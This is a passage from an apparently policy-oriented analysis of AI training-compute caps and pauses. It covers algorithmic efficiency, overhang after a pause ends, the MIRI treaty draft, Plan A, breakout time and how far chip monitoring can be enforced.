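| 3× for two years, then 10× | 4.0 |
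| 1.5× for five years, then 10× | 7.1 |

In the second path, researchers spend two years developing ideas they already had and then run into the limits of small experiments. The third path could occur if the models allowed under the cap became good enough to take over much of the research.

The last path would be dangerous for a government that relied on past trends. After five years of slow progress, efficiency would have improved only 7.6×, and at that pace the cap would seem likely to last another 12 years. If progress then sped up to 10× a year, the cap would last just over two. A government could reduce this risk by regularly checking how much compute the best methods need and lowering the cap when that amount fell faster than expected.

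### Who can afford the capability

The cost formula also determines how many developers can reach a capability. As costs fall, more developers can reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level with the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual or small research group. Hypothetical budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 show the timing. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, the company can afford a capability that costs $1 billion today in 3.4 years, and the individual or small group can afford it in 6.8. After 3.4 years, the investor's $1 billion buys 100 times as much effective compute as it did at the start.

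Large investors therefore tend to encounter new dangers first and can stay ahead as older capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues want developers and governments to prepare defences before others catch up. For example, a company could use its strongest model to find software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

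Without a slowdown, models as capable as the first dangerous one could soon become cheap to train. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which frontier models become able to help novices make biological weapons, and soon afterwards novices can afford to train such models themselves. Whether that happens depends on the rate of progress.

A cap in FLOP would change who reaches the capability first. At $1 billion for 10²⁷ FLOP, a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million. The investor and the mid-sized company could both afford the largest legal run on the first day, so the investor's bigger budget would no longer give it an advantage in training new models. After 6.3 years, when algorithms had closed the thousandfold gap, a run at the cap would cost only about $190,000. Thousands of organisations could then reach the capability at almost the same time, with little or no period in which only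 a few had it.

Pilz and colleagues describe something similar where performance has a natural ceiling. Once the leaders can no longer improve much, everyone else catches up. A pause differs because leaders may keep using the stronger models they trained before it, and could run far more copies of them. These models would help leaders defend against capabilities the models already have, but perhaps not against new ones.

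Secrecy would keep developers from all reaching a given capability at the same time. OpenAI described GPT-2's methods in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that efficiency gains now spread mainly when staff change jobs. Small developers may also benefit less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms could yield only about a 20× gain, compared with 32× from better hardware. Hobbyists would then take longer to reach the capability than the 3× rate implies.

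Supporters of a pause can reply that several years of delay would give everyone time to build defences before anyone had the capability. Pilz and colleagues accept that developers may have to halt together if models become too dangerous, but they expect this to work only while few organisations can build such models. In a long pause, the access effect would keep increasing that number. Pilz and colleagues think that stopping every one of these organisations might take global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and might still fail.

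Some dangerous systems may need so little compute that no plausible cap would affect them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow training runs 10,000 times larger than AlphaFold's.

### Magic's fiftyfold saving

The pretraining results that Magic published in September 2026 show both effects. Magic matched DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute (the access effect) and surpassed every open base model with a run ten times larger (the performance effect). Magic estimates that a model as good as the one from the larger run would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods.

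A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP imposed just before DeepSeek trained V4 Pro would have blocked that run but allowed Magic to reach the same pretraining loss within months. By Magic's figures, DeepSeek's run took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the cap. Magic's matching run took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixth of the cap.

The fiftyfold saving compares two developers at nearly the same time, so it isn't a yearly rate. DeepSeek released its preview in April 2026, and a fiftyfold gain in five months would extrapolate to about 12,000× a year. Magic had been working on its methods since at least late 2024 and attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model, optimiser, training objective and data.

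The saving also depends on what the model has to predict. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic reports a gain of 21× on mathematics papers, 48× on private code and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics problems. At the ordinary rate of progress of 3× a year, these gains would take 2.8 to 4.4 years. Magic aimed its training at coding and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news, so gains there are probably smaller. The tests measure only text prediction before post-training.

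The main lesson for anyone setting a cap is that F differs between developers. If progress is 3× a year and some developer is as efficient as Magic, a regulator who based the calculation on DeepSeek's methods would overestimate how long the cap would last by 3.6 years. The regulator needs the F of the most efficient developer, who may be small and may not have published anything.

### When the required run becomes too small to find

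A government can make a pause last longer by lowering the cap. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, cutting the cap by the same factor each year keeps the capability out of legal reach. But this works only down to the detection limit, so the longest that such a pause can last is

T = ln(F / detection limit) / ln a

Suppose inspectors can reliably find training runs of 10²³ FLOP or more. A capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today then stays out of reach for 8.4 years if the compute it needs falls by 3× a year, or for four years if it falls by 10× a year. After that, lowering the legal limit further won't stop someone willing to cheat, because inspectors can't reliably find the training run.

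If inspectors look for chips rather than training runs, a group can hide more computing power as chips improve. Suppose it can hide at most 1,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in secret. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, the group could reach the capability in 5.2 years, more than a year before a developer who obeyed the cap. If it could also replace its chips with the same number of newer ones, and chip speed rose 1.6× a year, it would need only 3.6 years.

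Splitting a run between sites would shorten the time further. Scher and Thiergart warn that under a treaty, a government might spread a secret run over several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Ten hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s could together perform up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, minus any losses from slow connections. With no such losses and no newer chips, the capability would come within reach in about three years at 3× a year, half the time that the legal cap appears to provide.

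## How far developers catch up when a pause ends

A pause can end before better algorithms or secret training runs make it ineffective. The law may expire, a government may repeal it or a developer may ignore it. Many opponents of pausing expect capabilities to rise very quickly when a pause ends, because researchers and chipmakers will have kept working during it and developers can then use all of that progress at once.

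Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate describes the objection that a pause would turn six months of gradual progress into one giant jump. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix problems in fairly simple systems first. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue harmful goals, to scenarios with sudden jumps in capabilities. Such jumps leave researchers less time to see what a system is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene.

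### Unused algorithms, spare chips and undeployed models

What builds up during a pause depends on what the pause restricts. If researchers keep finding better methods but are not allowed to train better models with them, an algorithmic overhang builds up. Larsen and colleagues expect a limit on pretraining loss to cause this, because companies would still have an incentive to improve their algorithms. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, which would speed up other developers while the limit was still in force.

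A chip overhang builds up when companies own more computing power than they may use to develop AI, which can happen even if they buy no new chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In its example, the share for capabilities research drops from 64% to 19%. A company that reversed this would have 3.4 times as much compute for capabilities research. Using the research production function's exponent of 0.4, that research would go about 1.6 times as fast.

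Undeployed capability builds up when developers have trained stronger models but are not allowed to use them. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag as requiring a company to do its AI research with models that are a set number of months old. If a 12-month lag ended suddenly, researchers would get a year's worth of model improvements at once, without waiting for a training run.

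Larsen and colleagues think almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. A training-compute cap set at the size of today's largest runs would create less algorithmic overhang than a complete halt, because developers could use each new method in runs within the cap.

### Resuming at the old pace or returning to the trend

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay by Zach Stein-Perlman for a group that researches the future of AI, describes two simplified models of what happens next. Let f(t) be the capability that the best model would have had at time t without a pause, and let T be the length of the pause in years. If progress merely resumes at its old rate, capability after the pause is

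f(t − T)

and everything arrives T years late. If developers jump back to where they would have been, capability soon returns to f(t), and the pause causes no lasting delay. In between, developers recover some fraction c of the lost progress, which gives

f(t − (1 − c) × T)

For example, if they recover three quarters of a two-year pause, the lasting delay is six months.

Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models but does not know where. One way to approach this is to ask how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, size matters most, and developers can skip the intermediate steps. If it would have been far weaker, developers need the years of learning in between.

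Full catch-up looks unlikely because developers learn from each generation of models. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same company had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, generate user data and help with research. A pause interrupts all this, so developers would restart with less money and experience than they would have had without it.

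### What two years of stored progress is worth

Suppose a government halts the training of frontier models for two years. Researchers keep improving algorithms 3× a year, and the compute that developers could use for training grows 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of computing power in AI chip sales. The effective compute available on the day the halt ends has grown by

(3 × 2.5)² ≈ 56

A 56× gain in effective compute would reduce pretraining loss by about 18% under the scaling relation from Kaplan and colleagues. Developers would have gained more without a pause, because companies also raise their spending on each run. The effective compute of frontier runs has been growing about 15× a year on the lower estimate, or 225× over two years. On a logarithmic scale, 56× is about three quarters of 225×, so the lasting delay would be about six months.

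The size of the jump changes a good deal if the pause also affects research or chip purchases:

| During the two-year halt | Gain from algorithms | Gain from chips | Effective compute on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip purchases continue | 9× | 6.25× | 56× |
| Research runs at half speed | 3× | 6.25× | 19× |
| Chip purchases stop, research continues | 9× | none | 9× |
| Chip purchases stop, and research slows because experiment compute stops growing | 4.4× | none | 4.4× |
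| AI assistance doubles the speed of research | 81× | 6.25× | 506× |

The fourth row uses the earlier model in which experiment compute is the only input to research. Even if nobody bought chips during the halt, chipmakers might have better designs ready by the end. But factories would need time to make the new chips, so the hardware progress would arrive gradually.

A government can also lift the limit in stages. If it allowed effective compute to grow 7.5× a year after the halt, developers could use new progress but none of the 56× stored during the halt. Effective compute would then stay two years behind where the same growth would have taken it without a halt. If the government allowed 15× a year, developers would use up the stored progress in 5.8 years, and at 30× a year they would use it up in 2.9 years.

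To avoid any jump in effective compute when the halt ends, the government would have to set the first FLOP limit at a ninth of the largest training run before the halt. Algorithms would have improved for two years, so a new run using as many FLOP as that one would have nine times its effective compute.

A larger stock of chips would also let developers run more copies of a new model. One commenter on the AI Impacts essay estimates that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but needs only about eight to run. The training cluster could therefore run over 1,000 copies as soon as training finished.

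### Whether progress really continues during a pause

The 56× figure depends on research and chip production continuing as before. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023, argues that they would not, because a pause would reduce demand for the chips, research, supporting software and new staff that developers need. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, so using up the overhang could take nearly as long as making the same progress without a pause.

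A commenter on the essay calculated that a three-year pause would end in a 32,000-fold jump, combining 64× from better chips, 64× from algorithms and 8× from higher spending. The chip figure is far too high because it assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. If performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, the same calculation gives about 700×. That would still be a very large jump, but it also depends on the amount companies are willing to spend doubling every year while they cannot train frontier models.

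The commenters' argument about chip demand is stronger, since companies would still need chips to run existing models and Nvidia also sells chips for games. One commenter thinks a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because most other research would continue.

Developers might find better algorithms when they cannot scale up. Stein-Perlman doubts this, since companies already had strong reasons to look for efficiency gains. Magic, which focused on efficiency because it lacked chips, achieved a fiftyfold saving, which is some evidence against his view. If methods found under a cap also worked in larger runs, the jump at the end of the pause would be bigger than past rates suggest.

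### When faster progress later outweighs the time gained

In December 2026, Larsen and colleagues modelled how AI capabilities would develop under a limit on model quality, a shift of compute away from research and a deployment lag. Their illustration of the algorithmic overhang assumes a cap on general capabilities. A company's AI capabilities could grow very quickly and return close to the original trend if the cap is relaxed or the company breaks it. Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss would create slightly less overhang, because companies could keep improving their models through post-training.

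They still favour the limit. They think an overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if the effect of faster progress later outweighs the extra time the delay provides.

For example, suppose that without a pause, models that are very useful for safety research would arrive in one year and dangerous models in three. A two-year pause begins today, and any catching up afterward happens at a steady pace over six months. A year of safety research with the useful models is worth v times as much as a year without them.

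| Pause | Useful models arrive | Dangerous models arrive | Time between them | Pause helps if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | – |
| Two years, no catch-up | 3.0 years | 5.0 years | 2.0 years | Always |
| Two years, three-quarters catch-up | 2.25 years | 3.5 years | 1.25 years | v is below 1.7 |
| Two years, full catch-up | 2.2 years | 3.0 years | 0.8 years | v is below 1 |

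With three-quarters catch-up, researchers gain six months overall but lose nine months of work with the useful models. Opponents of pausing tend to think v is high. Belrose argues that theorising about AI safety before capable systems existed led the field into dead ends. But the few safety researchers whom Astral Codex Ten asked in 2023 said they were still fully occupied with GPT-4, which suggests that better models would not have helped them much at the time. Stein-Perlman thinks time becomes more valuable as dangerous models get closer, so v may be higher now than in 2023.

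The timing of the pause can matter more than v. If the useful models already exist and dangerous ones are a year away, a two-year pause delays the dangerous ones to 2.2 years from now even with full catch-up, which gives researchers more than twice as long with the useful models. This is the reasoning behind what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause, which begins just before dangerous AI and lasts slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. But perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is.

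The speed of the catch-up matters too. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who worry about overhang often expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a couple of years. A pause would then greatly shorten researchers' time with advanced models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The essay describes this as unlikely, but OpenAI may be a counterexample. If gw is right about OpenAI's backlog of research, a company can use a large stock of untried ideas in one or two training runs.

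### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for past cases in which a technology stalled for outside reasons and then caught up because its inputs had kept improving, a pattern called overhang. It examined several hundred graphs from 21 of its own case studies and the 135 entries in a database on costs and production, and concluded that overhang is at least uncommon.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite reach the old trend before stalling again.

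Other cases looked similar on a graph but had different causes:

| Case | What happened | Why it is a poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cables | Progress stalled, then caught up with the old trend | The next design needed three changes at once, so the cause was technical |
| Particle accelerators | Slow periods alternated with fast ones | Old designs ran out of room for improvement until physicists invented new ones |
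| Alcohol under US Prohibition, 1920–1933 | People drank less after the ban than before it | No good cost data exist, but lower consumption gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost |
| Nuclear power | Tighter safety rules reversed a fall in costs | Even advocates expect deregulation to cut costs only about tenfold, far less than the old trend implies |

Navies between the world wars might be another example, because a treaty limited battleship building until 1936. Judging by the available figures, the US fleet, and perhaps the Italian one, caught up afterwards. But some of those figures seem to be wrong by a factor of ten, and countries at war build ships whether or not a treaty had limited them before.

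AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, scientists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Some of these have since been loosened, but they remain stricter than before the ban. A pause can also drive away investors and talented people, who may not return quickly. And if the paused industry was a major customer for an input, the input will probably improve more slowly.

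This last reason helps explain the land speed record. Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. AI developers, by contrast, are major buyers of chips.

The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because most of the technologies never went through a pause imposed from outside. AI may also differ from these technologies. One commenter argues that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper.

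### Restarting on worse terms

Halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position seems a "blunder" to Anton Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026). Leicht sees pacing differently because it lets society choose the speed of progress and adjust it.

Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026, explains why the position after a pause might be worse than today's. Leicht thinks there is little or no compute overhang today because researchers made the necessary breakthroughs about as early as computers allowed. Hardware shortages therefore still limit the speed of progress, and only large, visible companies can reach the frontier. Several private companies now lead the field, and democracies control most of the supply chain. After a pause, governments might lead instead, or developers might look for methods that need fewer chips and are harder to monitor.

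*contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that a pause gives people time to improve the situation rather than changing it at random. It also argues that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration expected once AI systems do research without humans. In a response, Leicht accepts that the original essay did not develop this part well, but expects a pause to damage AI companies and their investors so badly that others would take up AI development in different ways.

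wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, also expects investment to collapse. A pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of low funding, with only cheaper computing left to drive progress. This conflicts with the overhang objection. If investors left for years, developers would catch up very little, and the cost of a pause would be a long delay, not a sudden jump. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of AI development not restarting for an extremely long time is low.

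Some supporters of a pause do not want it to end on a fixed date. Holly Elmore, who leads protests for a pause, told Astral Codex Ten that most people asking for one want it to last until safety research succeeds or effective regulation exists, and to continue if neither happens. Stein-Perlman notes that an overhang does no harm while a limit holds and nobody evades it. Matthew Barnett doubts that an indefinite pause could last without increasingly harsh international pressure, and thinks it would otherwise collapse and release the overhang.

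A pause could end suddenly if the law behind it expired without renewal, a court struck it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightened a government into repealing it. Stein-Perlman recommends planning for what follows, for example by raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with safety audits of large training runs. He also warns that the United States might end a pause early because China was catching up. That would be especially harmful if the plan had been to keep the ceiling until developers slowly reached advanced AI under it.

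Competition with China would also make a gradual end to a pause harder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. How much of the overhang American companies then used, and how fast, would depend on how close China was.

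## Pauses that limit training size or algorithmic research

A cap on training runs weakens as algorithms improve, so a government that wants the cap to last has to keep lowering it, slow algorithmic research, or both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that does both. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would plausibly cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their treaty would delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

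### Training thresholds and the 16-chip limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it from day to day. The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an official list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
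| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, so the MIRI team set a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the limit. The team also wanted a buffer because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year. Magic's fiftyfold saving has already used up part of that buffer.

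The separate limit on further training deals with strong models that anyone can already download. Governments can't recall them, but they could stop people from improving them with a large amount of additional training.

Monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also help officials gauge progress. Developers would have to show the technical body their code and data before each run, and officials could test the resulting models. If models of a given size kept improving despite the treaty, officials would know that the thresholds were too high.

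In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, a council whose only initial members are the United States and China would have to approve the change, and either could veto it. This arrangement suits a sudden breakthrough better than a steady trend. To keep up with a threefold fall every year, the two governments would have to agree to repeated cuts, each of which would make more AI work illegal in both countries.

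The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to place it in a declared facility within 120 days and accept inspections. The team chose 16 to fit the training thresholds. Running 8-bit calculations at half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner outside the monitored facilities could easily reach the lower threshold but would find the upper one impractical.

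If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks just as fast. Suppose the right limit is 16 H100s on the first day. Two and a half years later it is a single H100, and soon after that it falls to the level of ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

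### The case for restricting research

To avoid that outcome, the draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that it is necessary in practice because capabilities come from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other.

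They have two reasons besides the steady threefold fall in compute requirements. Some advances arrive all at once, such as the Transformer, which they credit with cutting compute requirements 7.2-fold, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Such a jump might not give officials the time they would have during a steady decline to see that the treaty was failing. Researchers could also find an alternative to deep learning that needs so little compute that no plausible FLOP cap would contain it.

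The team hopes to keep the ban narrow, with little effect outside AI, but admits it may have to be fairly broad within the field. It expects enforcement to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The list of approved methods would also help, since an unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

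The proposal also depends on starting early. Once an AI system can do much of AI research, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before that point, partly because such a system could find efficient algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is already speeding up research considerably, so a treaty signed now would probably need stricter controls than the 2025 draft.

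### Plan A and the growth of training runs

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a different deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. The scenario delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research and keep progress closer to its historical pace.

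Under Plan A, governments would try to slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing. Forethought reports that the largest run would go from 10²⁶ FLOP today to 10³² in 2035. This millionfold rise over nine years averages 4.6× a year, close to the 5× at which frontier training compute has been growing. Even if algorithms stopped improving, effective compute would still grow 4.6× a year, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over half its recent pace, assuming that pace is 15× a year. The plan therefore also needs a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate.

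The reason for favouring progress from compute over progress from algorithms is that governments can count and locate chips. An algorithm is information, so a secret project can use it once someone publishes or leaks it. If developers make progress mainly by adding chips, monitored projects pull ahead of secret ones, which can't easily add chips.

The two plans also differ on how long a halt can safely last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, argues that a deal should achieve its aims within a decade or two because such deals tend to collapse. Its examples include New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, countries can no longer verify that their rivals comply. The essay suggests that modest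 measures could slow this progress, but that stopping it might take a general economic slowdown or measures that seem authoritarian.

The MIRI team would prefer a halt that lasts as long as the danger does. It accepts that a shorter pause, of perhaps five years, might reduce the risk substantially, but it does not want to rely on safety research succeeding in that time.

Larsen (2026), in the follow-up post *Plan A*, relays Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan's large supply of chips adds "dry tinder", meaning computing power that companies could quickly turn to capabilities research if the deal failed. Larsen suggests studying a version that limits compute instead of algorithms and thinks it would be easier to enforce. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement gives a personal estimate, with no supporting model in the discussion, that heavily restricting the compute supply could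 gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithmic research continued.

### How scale dependence changes both plans

Forethought argues that a training cap would last longer than the MIRI draft assumes. If past algorithms saved so much compute largely because training runs kept growing, then the compute needed for a given capability would fall more slowly than threefold a year while runs stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. The model by Whitfill and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A cap would then depend less on a research ban.

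How long a cap on training size can hold depends on how fast algorithms keep improving once compute stops growing. In the earlier example, the thousandfold gap closed in 6.3 years at 3× a year and in 10.8 years at the MIT group's fixed-compute rate of 1.9×. Both fall short of the decades the MIRI team wants. For the gap to last 30 years, algorithms could improve by no more than 1.26× a year. The lowest rate in the MIT figures, 1.13×, is below that limit, but it excludes gains from better data and post-training, so a government that wanted a 30-year halt could not safely rely on a cap alone.

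Scale dependence is a problem for Plan A because good algorithms gain a larger advantage over old methods in larger training runs, which makes them easier to notice. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100×, instead of 1,000× for a well-built one, so someone would be bound to notice.

The Transformer's efficiency advantage over older methods grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. An undiscovered method whose advantage grew as steeply might reduce the compute needed by 3× at 10²⁶ FLOP and by roughly 1,000× at 10³² FLOP. This extrapolates far beyond the tiny experiments that produced the trend, and future methods may scale quite differently. Still, it shows why algorithmic research becomes harder to restrain as the reward for finding better methods rises.

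Peter Barnett found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of past pretraining innovations. This need not contradict Forethought's optimism about caps, because Barnett measured the compute needed to discover a method, while Forethought is concerned with how much compute the method saves once developers use it. The Transformer took little compute to discover, and most of its estimated savings appeared only in far larger runs. A cap would do little to prevent such discoveries, but it would limit how much compute they save.

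That limit would end when the cap was lifted. If a method's savings grew with scale as the Transformer's did, a method that saved 3× at 10²⁴ FLOP would save about 50× at 10²⁷. Researchers could spend a long pause collecting methods that seemed only modestly useful, and developers would learn their full value in the first large runs afterwards. The overhang at the end of a pause could then be much larger than progress under the cap had suggested.

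Barnett's finding also makes research bans look harder to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, twice as many as Barnett's test allowed. Inspectors who watched only large clusters would miss much of the research they wanted to stop. Plan A has the same problem, and its growing training runs would make any discoveries more valuable.

### Limits stated as breakout time

Governments could base the limit on breakout time rather than a fixed number of FLOP. Breakout time is how long a country or company that abandons the rules would need to get from what the rules permit to a dangerous capability. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond.

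For a single training run, the time is easy to calculate:

run time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a government with 100,000 H100s leaves the treaty. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 290 days. If algorithms improve threefold a year, two years later the same chips could finish it in about 32 days. To keep the run at 290 days, the treaty would by then have to reduce the country's stock to about 11,000 H100s.

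A real breakout would also include time for research and preparation, which is much harder to estimate. Permitted models could speed up this work, so raising the capability limit both shortens the remaining distance and helps developers cover it faster. Iran's breakout time was easier to predict because enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more uranium. Supporters of this approach for AI therefore want to aim for an estimated breakout time of two or three years, in the hope that the true time is at least one year. Some would destroy the weights of the strongest existing models to achieve this.

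Breakout time puts algorithms, chips and existing models on one scale. If someone publishes a method that halves the compute needed to build superintelligence, governments can restore the breakout time by permitting fewer chips or weaker models. A fixed FLOP cap doesn't adjust for such advances. But nobody can observe breakout time directly, and governments that disagree about how hard superintelligence is to build would also disagree about whether a country was two years away from it or ten.

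Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft may leave breakout time too short because it lets existing chips keep running. If a country had to dismantle its chips and chip factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. The team chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of today's AI, while moving chips to known locations where other governments could disable them. The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production, so that no country could stockpile many chips before withdrawing.

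### The size at which enforcement fails

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, making sure that new chips enter monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They ask whether each task would still be possible if a violation required fewer chips.

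Monitoring declared chips remains effective, because inspectors watch each facility regardless of its size and can cut its power as a last resort. Tracking new chips also looks feasible, since only a few companies make the most advanced parts. Enforcement fails first at finding undeclared chips, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for detection at the computing power of roughly 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Facilities above that size are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues similarly describe clusters of 10,000 chips as probably easy to find, clusters of 1,000 as uncertain, and clusters below 100 as possibly quite difficult.

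The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It could also be too optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also leave out legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspections before technical limits do.

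If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only a 100-day run on 10,000 H100s after about three years. At 1.9× a year, this would take just over five years. *Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026), a summary of the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the necessary run requires more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

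The caps in several proposals already lie below this point. Four of the eight proposals specify a cap. The MIRI draft sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and the remaining two at 10²⁷. A 100-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 290 H100s. Inspectors could not count on spotting buildings with so few chips, so to enforce such a cap they would have to account for nearly every chip through sales records, declarations and whistleblowers.

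Those records have gaps. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide but could name the owners of 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If governments tracked all new chips from the start of an agreement, they would have to do this search only once, though each year of delay before signing gives them more chips to find.

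Plan A is more optimistic, according to Astral Codex Ten, with an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With 20 million chips in the world, 1.5% is 300,000. If these were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which matches outside estimates for the largest models of early 2026. Because the project would have enough chips for a large training run, the estimate of a decade depends on a shortage of chips slowing its research. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a secret project would take over ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one, especially if everyone else's research is public.

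### Costs of long pauses and monitoring

A long halt gives up whatever better AI would have provided, including medical advances. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses for industry and financial markets and the end of America's technological lead. Their draft keeps current models available and allows for specialised systems, but it would still block most improvements to general-purpose AI. Astral Codex Ten adds that a delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It argues that after some decades, the harms of further delay outweigh the benefits.

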